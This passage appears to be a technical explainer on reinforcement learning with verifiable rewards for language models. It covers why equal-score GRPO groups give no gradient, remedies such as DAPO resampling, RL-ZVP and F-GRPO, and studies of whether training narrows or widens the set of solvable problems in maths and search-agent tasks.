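Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

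If all eight answers score the same, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the reward contributes no gradient and only the KL penalty remains, if the developer uses one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 maths problems that a small Qwen model had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates and held the model close to its starting point instead of improving it.

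If each answer is correct with probability $p$, all eight score the same with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$. The last column of the table gives the average number of groups a developer must sample to get one with mixed scores.

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that all eight score the same | Groups sampled per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 80% (or 20%) | 17% | 1.2 |
| 95% (or 5%) | 66% | 3.0 |
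| 99% (or 1%) | 92% | 13 |

Groups with equal scores are common in practice. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no gradient. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but larger groups wouldn't help with the roughly 11% of problems whose recorded success rate was exactly 0 or 100%. In their simulation of training, the share of equal-score groups rose towards 100% as the policy mastered its prompts.

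They also proved that the update from a mixed group is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, that is 0.5 when four answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is.

### What an equal-score group leaves out

When every answer in a group is correct, the group produces no gradient, but the developer still has the standard because the checker can score any answer. The feedback lacks information about solutions the policy hasn't tried and qualities the checker doesn't score. Suppose all eight solutions to a geometry problem are correct and use coordinates. The checker would also accept a short argument from symmetry, but GRPO doesn't push the policy toward one. Even if one of the eight did use symmetry, it would score 1 like the others. A clear solution and a muddled one with the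 same final answer also get the same score.

All-wrong groups are a greater obstacle to learning. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers contains a correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

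A shortage of mixed groups doesn't fully explain slow learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts on which a model improved slowly. These prompts produced a mixed group 2.14 times per training run on average, compared with 3.13 times for prompts that the model learned. But 35 of the 156 produced at least as many mixed groups as the average prompt that the model learned.

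### Accurate scores that barely differ

Low reward variance slows learning no matter how accurate the scores are, and equal scores are the extreme case, with zero variance. When a checker gives 1 or 0 and the success rate is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%.

Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect of low variance with an accurate reward model, which they made by shrinking the gaps between their simulated evaluator's scores without changing the ranking. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with these scores, with the evaluator's original scores, and with several learned reward models. The table shows four of these, normalised to the same scale.

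| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, with gaps shrunk | 0.11 | 100% |
| Evaluator, original scores | 0.26 | 100% |
| Reward model trained only on outside responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| Reward model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% |

The policy's true quality rose much more slowly with the shrunken scores than with the less accurate reward models. Across all the models tested, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. With longer training, though, the learned reward models led to overoptimisation.

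The last two rows also show that on-policy comparisons help a reward model separate the policy's responses. Its scores for those responses had twice the variance when it was trained on them rather than on outside responses. Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model can differ between policies because each policy writes different responses.

GRPO partly compensates for low variance by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. This cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores, but it can't create a difference when all the scores are the same.

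### DAPO's resampling

The best-known remedy for equal-score groups is to replace them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, do this in three steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt and check them.
2. Discard every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
3. Continue with new prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 answers per prompt. Adding this step raised its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any change they made to GRPO. They added it last, so the gain may depend on the other changes. Although the method generated more answers, total training time hardly changed, because the longest answers took up most of the generation time anyway and the model needed fewer updates.

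*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that resampling used more compute without improving accuracy. But the paper describes a filter that can remove the correct answers from a group and leave the worse ones. DAPO discards whole groups, so the two experiments may not have tested the same method.

A more serious criticism, from *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that DAPO discards most of the hard prompts and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty, because it samples the same number of answers to every prompt. *Reinforce-Ada* samples more answers to hard prompts, which gives the policy more chances to produce a correct one. *LEEPS* (2026) reduces wasted sampling by predicting which prompts will give mixed scores before the policy answers them.

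DAPO's resampling keeps the batch full of useful gradients, but it drops the geometry problem that the policy always solves with coordinates, so the policy still learns nothing from that problem.

### Learning from equal-score groups

In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) keep groups whose answers all get the same score. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards the answers in an all-correct group and penalises those in an all-wrong one. It sets the strength of each token's signal according to the policy's entropy at that token, so tokens where the policy was undecided count differently from those where it was nearly certain. It still uses ordinary GRPO for mixed groups.

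Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO with two Qwen3 models on six maths benchmarks. The gain was much smaller, 0.1 to 0.3 points, when *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) independently tested it by adding it to a stronger version of GRPO that reuses earlier prompts. RL-ZVP also isn't designed to find new solutions. If all eight correct answers use coordinates, rewarding them all may make coordinates even more common.

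*DSDR* (2026) adds a bonus for correct answers that differ from the others in the group, so an all-correct group gets unequal scores again. If only one solution used symmetry, it would get the highest score. The bonus adds a goal that the checker doesn't measure, whereas exploration bonuses for preference data are meant to reveal what the evaluator wants.

But GRPO handles such bonuses poorly, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. In a group of two, if the bonus is the difference between the answers, both get the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels it. In larger groups, GRPO still captures less than half of a bonus based on differences between pairs. The paper's corrected version, Team-GRPO, also credits each answer with its effect on the rewards of the others.

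On GlobalOpinionQA, where the aim was to match the spread of human opinion, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer and ended further from human opinion than the untrained model. Team-GRPO cut the error from 0.20 to 0.08. The task has no single correct answer, so the result shows how to train for diversity but not whether diversity helps a model solve more maths problems.

### Whether training narrows the solutions found

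Researchers usually use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, to measure the range of problems a model can solve. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which training on checkable answers raised pass@1, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when both had many attempts.

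For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 0.05% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 56%.

#### Rare solutions in mixed groups

Replacing equal-score groups doesn't prevent this. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out that a mixed group can still lack a rare correct solution. Let μ be the policy's chance of any correct answer, τ its chance of the rare one and $N$ the group size. The probability that a group has mixed scores but doesn't contain the rare solution is

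$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

If μ is 50% and τ is 2%, this probability is 48% with groups of two, 84% with eight, 52% with 32 and 8% with 128. When a group produces an update but doesn't include the rare solution, training can strengthen the common solutions at the rare one's expense, even though the checker would have accepted both. Very small groups often produce no update, which protects rare solutions, while very large groups usually include them.

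Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model show a similar pattern. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by $(1-s)^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is the share of correct answers and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. In a group of eight answers, the advantages are multiplied by 0.35 if seven are correct and by 0.94 if one is correct. This nearly restored the base model's pass@256 without extra sampling, and the correct solutions were more varied than with GRPO.

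A trained model can score higher than the base model even with many attempts. CISPO, another method that compares answers within a group, reached a pass@256 of 73.2% without this weighting and 76.8% with it, both above the base model. A fall in pass@256 also doesn't always mean that the model has lost alternative solutions to the same problem. Plyusov and colleagues saw pass@k fall in mazes with only one correct route, so the model had become less likely to solve some of them at all.

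#### A proof that gains have a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that some narrowing can be unavoidable. In Liu's model, the policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies that it uses for all prompts. If each strategy is the only one that solves some of the prompts, any change that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt.

Suppose algebra solves 70% of the problems, geometry solves the other 30%, and the policy uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. If training moves the policy to 90% algebra, pass@1 rises to 66%, but its success rate on the geometry problems falls from 50% to 10%. With 16 attempts per problem, the old policy solves almost all of them and the new one solves about 94%.

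This result depends on strategies being specialised, because if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, training can concentrate on it without losing anything. Even with specialised strategies, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large $k$ only if the base model's hardest prompts depend on strategies with below-average success. Liu's model also keeps the strategies themselves fixed, so the proof doesn't rule out training that improves a strategy or produces a new one.

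#### Agents that search for information

The clearest evidence of widening comes from agents that use a search tool. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions. They tested it on 100 "bridge" questions, such as "What is the nationality of this film's director?", where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the answer. Each agent had 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

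| Model | Correct on first attempt | Questions solved within 64 attempts | Distinct search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 77 | 40.1 |
| SFT on the same 200 questions | 27.4% | 73 | 14.7 |
| GRPO | 33.5% | 81 | 45.5 |

GRPO made the agent slightly less reliable on the first attempt, but the trained agent solved five questions that the original model couldn't and failed only one that the original could solve. Its lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the pattern in most maths studies. GRPO also kept the agent's searches varied, while training it to imitate expert searches made them much more alike.

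These counts are so small that, if gains and losses were equally likely, a split of at least five to one in GRPO's favour would occur 11% of the time. Failing 64 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question either, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training mostly shifted probability towards strategies the original model already had. The agent may therefore have made very rare solutions common enough to find, which is still a useful form of widening.

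They also trained a version with an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of pages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. It solved 78 bridge questions, four new ones and three fewer old ones. The novelty reward therefore seemed unnecessary, though the comparison is incomplete because a memory conflict on the cluster stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000. The ordinary GRPO agent had also solved only 78 at step 850 before finishing with 81, so the novelty version might have matched or passed it with the full training.
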